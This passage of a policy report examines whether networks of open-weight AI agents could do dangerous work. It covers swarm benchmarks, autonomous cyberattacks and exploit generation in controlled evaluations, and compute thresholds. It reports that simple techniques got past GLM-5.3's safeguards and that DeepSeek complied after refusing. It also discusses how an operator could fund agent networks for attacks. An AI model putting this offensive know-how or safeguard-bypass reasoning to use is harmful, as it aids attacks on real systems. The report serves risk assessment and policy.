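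The workers' records suggest that the two tests differ because writing a program let workers build on earlier contributions, while finding a proof was mainly a search. The final programs drew, directly or through other versions, on 82 to 93 percent of all contributions and usually appeared near the end of the run. The winning proofs drew on only 21 to 33 percent and typically appeared in the first fifth of the run, after which the workers mostly compared candidates.

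Records of failed experiments can be useful too. In a 72-hour search for a better neural network design, one worker picked up another's failed experiment 49.5 hours later and extended the idea, and the extended version became part of the final design.

GitSwarm is weaker evidence about large networks than these scores might suggest. The workers on both benchmarks ran on closed models, with GPT-5.5 used for the headline results. Only five worked at once, so most of the 500 sessions ran one after another. A single machine could follow the same procedure with one worker at a time, but would take longer. Shah and colleagues also did not test workers with the same budget but no access to earlier work, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from the shared history and how much from starting each worker afresh.

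The lack of a central planner did not clearly help either. In a small trial on nine programming tasks, scores averaged 62.1 percent when the final version was chosen by nomination and 64.4 percent when one agent chose it, a difference within the variation between runs. The more useful finding for agent networks is that work can build up without anyone assigning it. But all the workers belonged to one operator and shared one repository. Nominations would be much less trustworthy in a network that strangers could join.

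### Swarms built on open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have begun to train them to run teams of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's Kimi as the clearest public example. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 30 trillion tokens in two rounds, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). By the usual formula, its pretraining took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold but doesn't include reinforcement learning.

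Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train K2.5 as an orchestrator. The training tasks involved many sources or many lines of reasoning, and a single agent could hardly finish them within its limits. Moonshot never instructed the model to split the work, but splitting it was the practical way to finish. The orchestrator decides how many sub-agents to create and what each should do. K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and K2.6, from later in 2026, can use up to 300 over 4,000 steps.

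Moonshot tested the swarms mainly on web research. BrowseComp requires finding facts that are hard to find, and WideSearch requires collecting many facts to fill a table. The middle column of scores below is for a single agent that discards its history when its working memory fills up.

| Model and test | One agent | One agent, history discarded | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
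| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7 | Not given | 79.0 |
| K2.5, Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | Not given | 58.3 |
| K2.6, BrowseComp | Not given | 83.2 | 86.3 |

The swarm leads the single agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but by only 3.5 once the single agent can clear its history. Much of the swarm's advantage there evidently came from keeping each agent's working memory short, which one agent can also do. The largest remaining gain, 16.7 points, was on a test that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work.

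A better base model raised scores more than a swarm did. K2.6 working alone scored 83.2 on BrowseComp and 80.8 on WideSearch, higher than the K2.5 swarm on both. The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent. Moonshot made all of these measurements itself, and Zhang treats the swarm-size figures as reported capacity, not as independently reproduced results.

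Moonshot has also released an early version of Claw Groups, a feature that is close to an agent network. K2.6 coordinates agents that run on laptops, phones or cloud machines and can use any model, according to Kimi's release announcement. It matches tasks to each agent's skills and reassigns a task when an agent stalls. Moonshot's benchmark figures cover the swarm but not these mixed groups.

An outside test was less favourable to K2.5. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 examples of eight tasks. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer a question itself. It had to create sub-agents, choose a model for each from a common pool and combine their results.

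| Orchestrator | Open weights? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | Yes | 40.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 25.2 |

K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, but it did not save the most time and ranked below three other open-weight models. It scored 12 on SwarmBench's version of wide search, the second-lowest of the ten results. One possible reason is that Moonshot trained K2.5 with its own scaffold, while Gao and colleagues used a different scaffold and different sub-agents. If so, a model's skill at running a swarm may not carry over well to a network of mixed machines and models. However, K2.5 was the best open-weight model at tracing the cause of system failures and at a treasure-hunt game.

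The models in the sub-agent pool scored between 18 and 24 working alone. Most of them are small, so comparing them with a team led by GPT-5.4 mixes the effect of the team with the effect of a stronger model. Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a closer comparison because Gao and colleagues tested it both alone, where it averaged 23.8, and as an orchestrator, where it averaged 33.1. However, it did worse as an orchestrator at downloading batches of files, and the two arrangements had different budgets. Across the models, combining the sub-agents' results was a weaker skill than splitting up the task or assigning the parts.

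Virk and colleagues had a similar problem with MiniMax-M2.5, another open-weight model. It did well enough as a worker, but it struggled as an orchestrator even when its only decision was which earlier solution each worker should start from. They used the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator instead. With 60 attempts in total, this arrangement beat the best fixed plan on four of five optimisation tasks and roughly tied on the fifth.

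The fixed plans ranged from five agents working through 12 rounds to 30 agents working through two. The plan with 30 agents was never the best, because it left too little time to refine a promising solution. The orchestrator added only 7.7 percent to the output tokens, so a network of open-weight workers could get a little guidance from a closed model, but it would then depend on a company that could cut it off. Open-weight models have improved since these tests, and K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 both date from early 2026, but neither result suggests that a model good enough to do the work can automatically organise it.

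### What a network could do that one agent could not

The best-supported claim is that networks can do a larger volume of work. A network can download thousands of files, search many sources or test many programs in a fraction of the time one agent needs. When the work has a deadline, that speed can determine whether it gets done at all, as with a proof that takes 88 hours instead of a century. In principle, though, one agent could do the same work given enough time.

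A network can plausibly turn a rare success into a dependable one on formal proofs, programs with thorough tests, and design problems with an accurate score. Searching software for vulnerabilities is a very similar task. These gains require that each attempt has some chance of success, that attempts differ enough from one another, and that there is a verifier that takes little compute to run and rarely accepts a wrong answer.

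There is less evidence that networks gain abilities that are new in the strict sense. GitSwarm's workers assembled programs that probably no single session could have written, but one agent could also have produced them if it kept its files, started fresh conversations and had enough time. For a network to do something that such an agent never could, its members would have to contribute something that cannot be brought together in one place, such as private data or a combination of skills that no single model has. None of the experiments with Kimi, SwarmBench, SwarmResearch or GitSwarm isolates a gain of this kind.

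Networks help least on tasks whose results are slow or expensive to check. If each attempt requires a laboratory experiment, a thousand agents can propose a thousand designs in an afternoon, but the laboratory still has to test them one by one. An operation against a live system also allows few repeated attempts, because a failure may alert the defenders and change the odds for every later attempt.

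## Dangerous capability in open-weight models

By late 2026, single open-weight models could complete complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, a few months after the best closed models. Most, and perhaps all, of these open-weight models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The American thresholds would therefore miss this capability even if nobody built a network. Evaluators have mostly tested one model at a time, so what a network would add is much less clear.

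### The lag behind closed models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

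AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, that ranged in difficulty from beginner level, for someone with technical training, to a level requiring more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second, longer test was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

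| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest closed model, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, less than 7 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Same run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $85 |
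| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

The range of four to seven months best describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model that was itself behind the frontier. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

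At the developers' advertised prices, one network run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A network of cheap agents would replace one good attempt with many weaker ones. AISI's averages do not show whether 71 runs that usually stop early would include one that gets as far as Opus 4.5.

AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates the capability of open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks but complied when AISI tried again.

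### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and their successors

Later in July, AISI tested Kimi K3 with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

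From that one success, AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. But a real network could be much harder to attack, because the simulated one has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a route through it.

Kimi K3 did less well on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in browser software and scores how far it gets towards an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

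Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them. Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest problems, which involve finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge than with reliability over long operations. A network of agents could narrow that gap, since organisation can sometimes improve reliability.

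Zhipu AI (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 in August. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

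In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and made it available only to selected organisations because of its cyber abilities. The researchers found that both models are strong at building complete exploits without help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and benefits from the claim that open release is dangerous, but its finding on capability agrees with the results from Irregular and Japan.

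The most concrete result comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this in an offline copy of a realistic environment, and each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing.

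The full cost was much higher. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the environment and running early experiments. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser, where the attacks failed. Someone starting from nothing would face similar costs, but a group with a working set-up could reuse it for each new version.

Estimates of the current lag between open-weight and closed models depend on the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The gap was smaller in a test by the evaluation company Vals, where a DeepSeek model was only slightly behind OpenAI's restricted cyber model, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). Both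 gaps are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or replace old software.

Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. However, Ament and colleagues note early benchmark results suggesting that K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. If that is right, general coding skill alone may produce much of the capability that Moonshot tried to remove.

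### What this means for the thresholds

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Irregular. This raises the earlier estimate of its training compute to between 9 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still well below the American thresholds. There is no good estimate for GLM-5.3, but it would have needed about 15 times as much pretraining as GLM-5 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

A model that can sometimes take over a small company network without help from other agents is therefore exempt from the American laws. This supports Hooker's view that training compute is a weak proxy for risk, and it suggests that agent networks add to an existing gap. No test described here comes close to measuring whether these models can cause a catastrophe on the scale that California's law defines.

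### Does the system matter more than the model?

If a good scaffold can make a small model dangerous, a network of agents could run on hardware that many people own. Otherwise, the network would need the largest open-weight models. Whether a scaffold can do this became a public dispute after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

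Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Fort gave small or cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models he tried, most of them open-weight, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the debate had already moved from whether small models could find such flaws to whether they could recognise safe code.

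Fort concludes that a company's advantage in this field comes from the system around the model. He expects a thousand adequate searchers to find more flaws than one brilliant one, because cheap models can examine everything while an expensive model has to guess where to look. This is the simplest argument for an agent network, although Fort was writing about defence.

The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Fort had already isolated the relevant code and told the models how it fitted into the larger program. In a real search, an agent would have to find that code among perhaps hundreds of thousands of files. The models' results also differed sharply on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b identified the whole problem, Kimi K2 identified part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

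A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after a programmer had repaired it. Fort ran six of the models three times each on both versions of the code. They found the flaw in every run on the original but reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

False alarms at that rate would overwhelm a large search. If a network examined 10,000 pieces of code, reported all ten that contained a serious flaw, and also reported two thirds of the safe ones, only ten of its roughly 6,700 reports would be right. The rate may be much lower on ordinary code, which resembles flawed code less closely than repaired code does.

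Fort accepts the result and argues that it shows why the surrounding system matters, because that system has to remove the false alarms. He also says the experiment does not show open models carrying out the whole process, from finding this flaw to turning it into an attack. None of the models proposed the method Mythos had used to build its exploit, though some suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

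Critics objected that the prompts gave too much away, especially for the OpenBSD flaw, where the question hinted at the kind of mistake. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, ran a harder test. It gave several open-weight and closed models tools and the files containing the two flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right part of the file.

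AISLE replied with results from its commercial system. Mythos had found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that experts have checked many times. After the curl developers fixed it, AISLE's system found six more. AISLE also found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models, this time without isolating the code by hand, but it did not report doing the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

The curl result is good evidence that a well-built system can beat a stronger model on a particular program. It is weaker evidence about small open-weight models, because AISLE's system uses a range of models and the company had been studying curl since 2025. Mozilla's experience, however, favors the stronger model. It credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in Firefox in April 2026.

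Tests that keep the system fixed and change only the model show how much the model matters for exploits. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview. These results fit Fort's own suggestion that a good system can make up for a weaker model when the task is to recognise a flaw in a small piece of code, but that building a working attack depends much more on the model.

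### New flaws found with an open-weight model

An August 2026 report on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, goes further than AISLE's experiment by starting with whole programs. Its author, the security engineer Niels Provos, built a workflow in which an orchestrator sends specialised agents to investigate a program. The orchestrator relies on a journal of the agents' findings and never reads the program itself. Each agent starts with an empty conversation and reads the saved work.

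The workflow also includes a verifier. Agents identify a possible flaw by reading the code, then have to demonstrate it by running the code. This requires more computation but removes many false alarms of the kind the small models produced in AISLE's test.

Provos first tried the workflow on the OpenBSD flaw, which he knew well because he had added the faulty code in 1998. That run used closed Claude models and needed some human guidance. He then improved the workflow and ran it on other widely used programs, where it found flaws that nobody had reported. One of these runs used only the open-weight model GLM 5.1. Without human guidance, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library and produced a test that confirmed the flaw.

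The open-weight model did not do all the work. Provos judged how serious the flaw was by working through it by hand with Claude Opus 4.7, which he considered better at deep analysis. Nobody built a complete exploit. GLM 5.1 used about 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models, but its total cost was about $30, similar to that of the cheaper Claude model.

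A smaller model based on Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow, so GLM 5.1 ran on Zhipu AI's own servers throughout. This suggests that building a network from ordinary home computers would be difficult. Provos concludes that the quality of the base model still limits what a workflow can achieve, but that the best open-weight models are now good enough for this kind of search. That agrees with the experiments on benign tasks, in which teams helped middling models more than very weak ones.

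### Harm that takes volume more than skill

Small models could still matter for fraud and disinformation, where each message is easy to write and the harm comes from the number of messages. In *Small models, big threats*, a study of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND found that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

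Puri then estimated the computation needed to repeat past campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and fake images. He broke each campaign into the text, sound and images it required, measured the computation needed to generate them on an NVIDIA V100 chip, and varied uncertain quantities such as message length. Ten V100s, which someone could buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars, provided more computation than his upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

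These are estimates of the computation required, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that such small models could run the campaigns successfully. If they can, one owner with a few chips could run the campaigns without a large training run or a scattered network, and an agent network would add volume. Puri also found that several ordinary business and research tasks need more computation than the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would catch legitimate users.

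### Biology

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested whether the model would answer sensitive biological questions, and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the test provides some evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but very little about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

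GLM-5.2's general knowledge of science is close to the frontier. On GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology questions, it scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview scored 93 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was larger on a set of science olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83 percent. Besides the knowledge that exam questions measure, a laboratory project requires practical skill, materials and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

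An open-weight model mainly helps someone with harmful intentions by giving them access to a system whose refusals they can remove and whose conversations no company can monitor. One copy is enough for this. A thousand copies could read more papers and compare more plans, but physical work would soon limit how much that helped.

A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose agents can do a share s of a project's work, and n agents do that share n times as fast as one. The project then takes:

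time with n agents / time with one agent = (1 − s) + s / n

If reading and planning take 30 percent of a project's time and laboratory work takes the rest, a thousand agents shorten the project by only about 30 percent. A million agents would save almost no additional time.

Biology also lacks a quick way to check a plan, because a computer can't reliably tell from the text whether a laboratory procedure will work. A better base model would improve each plan, so it could increase the danger more than adding agents would.

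### The missing test of larger networks

None of the public evaluations described here appears to measure how dangerous capability changes as the number of open-weight agents grows. Such a test may exist, since governments do not publish all their evaluations. AISI, for example, kept its 2025 tests of open-weight models internal until it used them for comparison a year later. Without a published test, any claim about what a thousand agents could do in a cyberattack rests on results from single agents, small teams and harmless tasks.

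The nearest published work varies how many tokens a model uses or how many times it runs. AISI recorded how far each model got on The Last Ones as it used more tokens, but each run was separate. The security researcher known as LiveOverflow found that small models can detect the same flaws as large ones if they run several times, but did not count the false alarms.

*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) comes closest to testing a network of agents, because it combines models. Lebovic tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on ten simulated break-ins, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own, but it approached the problems differently, so using both models achieved more than using either alone. This fits the finding that teams with several model families make fewer shared mistakes. The result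 shows the benefit of adding a different model, but not whether adding many copies of the same model would help.

Little can be inferred from existing results. For example, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If its true success rate is 10 percent and runs are independent, 29 runs would have about a 95 percent chance of including a success. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so reaching the same 95 percent chance could take as few as 6 runs or as many as 1,200.

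The reason models fail also matters. If GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lost track of a long plan, agents that start afresh and share saved work might get further, as they did when building programs. If it lacked the skill for the next step, more copies would probably stall at the same place. Irregular thinks the gap is mostly about reliability, which favours the first, more worrying explanation, but it was describing Kimi K3, a stronger model.

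A useful test would run the same open-weight model with one, ten, a hundred and a thousand agents. One version would keep the total number of tokens fixed, to show whether organisation helps by itself. Another would give each agent its own token budget, since each new machine in a real network adds computing power. Evaluators would also need to compare agents that share their work with agents that attempt the task separately. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell a new ability from the effect of more attempts.

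AISI and CAISI already have a simulated network and results from single models, but to test many agents together they would have to add defenders who notice and respond to failed attempts. In the current version of The Last Ones, the attacker loses only tokens when a run fails, so a test with a thousand agents would make large networks of agents look more capable than they would be against a company watching for attacks.

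## What volunteer computing has achieved

In spring 2020, people around the world lent more than a million devices to Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move. The devices passed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or one exaflop, a speed that no conventional supercomputer had reached. One project can therefore assemble scattered hardware on a very large scale within a few months. But participation later fell sharply, and an agent network would only partly meet the conditions that made such projects work.

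### Work units and duplicate results

Many volunteer projects run on BOINC, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), a paper by the software's lead developer, describes how it works. A project's server divides a large calculation into independent jobs, often called work units. Volunteers install a client program, which downloads a job from the server, runs it in the background, uploads the result and asks for another.

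Folding@home works in much the same way. When it began in 2000, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take one computer thousands of years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021). Researchers found ways to divide the problem into smaller simulations that could run separately. A volunteer's machine contacts the servers only at the start and end of a work unit, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days.

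Independent units can still build on earlier results if the project works in rounds. To study the coronavirus, Zimmerman and colleagues ran a batch of simulations, mapped the protein shapes that appeared, and started the next batch from the most promising ones. They then started much longer simulations on Folding@home from a wide range of these shapes. The agents in GitSwarm similarly saved and reused partial work.

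Volunteers' machines sometimes return wrong results. Overheated processors make arithmetic errors, and some volunteers have faked results to climb the rankings. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes BOINC's basic design principle, which is to treat everything except the project's own servers as unreliable and possibly malicious. The usual safeguard is to send each job to two computers with different owners. If the results agree, the server accepts them. Otherwise it sends the job to a third computer, and keeps sending it to more until enough results match.

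Checking everything twice wastes half the computing power, so BOINC also tracks each machine's reliability. Once a machine has returned enough confirmed results in a row, the server duplicates its jobs only occasionally. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, reduced the loss to a few percent this way, according to the project's own account, *SETI@home* (2025).

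Different processors round numbers differently, so two results can count as agreeing without being identical. SETI@home accepted two results if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz and measures such as signal power were within 1 percent. In some physical simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these, BOINC can restrict duplicate tasks to machines of the same type.

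In 2020, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), which looks for prime numbers that are one less than a power of two, found a more efficient way to check its results. Each test now produces a proof file, which another computer can verify with less than 0.5 percent of the work of repeating the test, according to the GIMPS website. The older method was so slow that, after finding a record prime in December 2018, volunteers did not finish rechecking all the smaller candidates until September 2026.

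### Participation and computing power

SETI@home started in May 1999 and reached about a million active participants during roughly a year of worldwide press coverage, after which participation gradually declined. Between 2006 and 2020 the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but the project's speed rose sixfold because the computers improved and many gained graphics processors (GPUs).

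The table gives speeds in petaflops, where one petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Project | Date | Active participation | Speed in petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 2006 | 350,000 computers | 0.1 |
| SETI@home | 2020 | 140,000 computers | 0.6 |
| Volunteer projects together | Late 2018 | 700,000 devices | 93 |
| Rosetta@home | Late 2018 | Not given | About 1 |
| Folding@home | Early 2020 | About 30,000 devices | Not given |
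| Folding@home | Spring 2020 | Over a million devices | 1,010 |
| GIMPS | December 2025 | 23,673 computers | 5.2 |

The 2018 figures come from Anderson. Rosetta@home, which studies protein structure, has published little about its current size. The University of Washington's *CPU performance* (2026) lists 35 of the project's computers in June 2026, with a combined speed of 0.008 petaflops, but it seems to include only the most common processors.

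Folding@home's figure for spring 2020 is a cautious estimate. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the processors participating over three days, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and assumed that each was slower than a model released before 2015. The resulting total was still five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer. The project had grown from about 30,000 devices in less than three months, while many people were stuck at home and wanted to help.

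By March 2025, Folding@home had about 8,000 to 12,000 active users, according to a volunteer citing third-party statistics in *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a thread on the project's forum. These statistics count anyone who completes a work unit in a week. One user may own several devices, so the figure is not comparable with the million devices of 2020, but the fall is still very large. Another volunteer in the thread blamed the electricity bills that began to arrive after an enthusiastic first month.

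GIMPS has kept going with a small, committed group. Its *PrimeNet Activity Summary* (2026) shows 1,213 active users in the 30 days to 3 January 2026, out of 288,753 who had ever registered. Active users had an average of about 20 computers each.

Recruitment has limited these projects far more than the supply of hardware has. Anderson estimated that the world's consumer devices could realistically provide hundreds of exaflops. In 2018 volunteers provided less than a thousandth of that. Intel, HTC and Samsung had each promoted their own versions of the BOINC client, but none brought a significant lasting increase in volunteers.

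An exaflop is also less impressive than it was in 2020. An H100 runs at close to a petaflop, so about a thousand of them would match Folding@home's peak. This comparison overstates the H100's relative speed, because its figure is for the less precise arithmetic that AI models use. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also warn against applying Folding@home's raw speed to AI, which involves very different calculations. Still, the number of machines in a network is a poor guide to how much work it can do.

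SETI@home, one of the older projects, performed about 6 × 10²³ operations in its whole existence, around 6 percent of the EU threshold. The ten thousand agents in the earlier example would perform twice that many operations in a year just by generating text.

### Which conditions an agent network would share

Volunteer computing suits large batches of jobs where the number finished per day matters more than how soon any one is done. Anderson notes that BOINC does not directly support jobs that depend on one another, or work that has to finish as quickly as possible. An agent network's work suits volunteer computing when the network makes many attempts at one proof or searches many programs for flaws, but not when it attempts an intrusion where each step depends on the last. Work that builds up gradually, as in GitSwarm, falls between these cases and could proceed in rounds.

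Agents need to send less data than most scientific projects do. They mainly exchange text, and a million tokens take up only a few megabytes. SETI@home sent out so much telescope data that it filled its research centre's internet connection and had to rent a faster one. Agents have this advantage as long as each machine can run the whole model by itself.

Checking results by duplication would work much less well because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two correct answers rarely match. A network could fix the random choices and send duplicates to machines of the same type, as BOINC does for sensitive simulations. Matching outputs would then suggest that both owners had run the model properly, but would not show that the answer was right. The network would still need a way to verify answers, and GIMPS's proof files show how useful a check that takes little computation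 can be.

Public support would be hard to get for a harmful purpose. *SETI@home* describes how the scientific goal, message boards, teams and rankings kept volunteers interested, with the rankings leading some people to buy powerful computers just for the project. Anderson cites studies in which only 5 to 10 percent of people who learned about volunteer computing took part, even though the causes were harmless. An agent network that openly planned cyberattacks would presumably attract far fewer volunteers and draw the attention of the police.

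But an operator with money may not need volunteers. In October 2024, Luke Durant, a former NVIDIA employee, found the largest prime then known by using discounted cloud GPUs in 17 countries. The search took nearly a year. Ordinary PCs had found every record prime for the previous 28 years. Durant used GIMPS's software and reported his results to its server, but he organised the hardware himself.

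The cost of renting computing power used to be a much bigger obstacle. Anderson estimated that a one-petaflop volunteer project cost its scientists about $100,000 a year, while renting the same power from Amazon would have cost $42 million. AI chips have lowered the cost of renting. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7 million. At the same rental price, generating the text that ten thousand agents produce in a year would cost about $840,000. The true cost would be higher, because agents also have to read and because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training models. But a criminal group or a government could afford even several times that amount, and would not need to recruit a million volunteers.

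The established projects also depend on known institutions. Volunteers let a project run software on their computers, which is easier to accept from a university than from a stranger. The institution pays for the servers and staff, and its problems affect the project. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports a chaotic year in which the US government cut some research grants and threatened others.

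An agent network could do without a famous name if it paid for its machines, but it would still need a way to assign work and store results. GitSwarm had no central planner, but its agents shared one repository that belonged to one operator. If a network relied on a single server like this, shutting down that server would stop the whole network, however many machines it used.

### Training models over the internet

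Several groups have trained language models on scattered hardware, which is harder than running a volunteer project because the machines have to keep updating the same parameters. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute hardware and no central organisation is in charge. They found in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

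Newer training methods require much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares a summary of how its parameters have changed. The sites average these changes, update their copies and continue. The company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1 in 2024, with up to 14 sites and 112 H100 GPUs. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then took about eight minutes to exchange their updates.

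For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used scattered hardware to turn an existing model into a reasoning model. Some benchmark results suggested that the new model was worse than the original. Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether scattered training caused this, because the study that reported those results also raised doubts about reinforcement learning in general.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run of the same name, the largest of this kind up to March 2026. Unlike INTELLECT-1, the run was open to anyone with suitable hardware. Participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, so each 20-minute period of training needed only about 70 seconds of communication. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 at a time on average.

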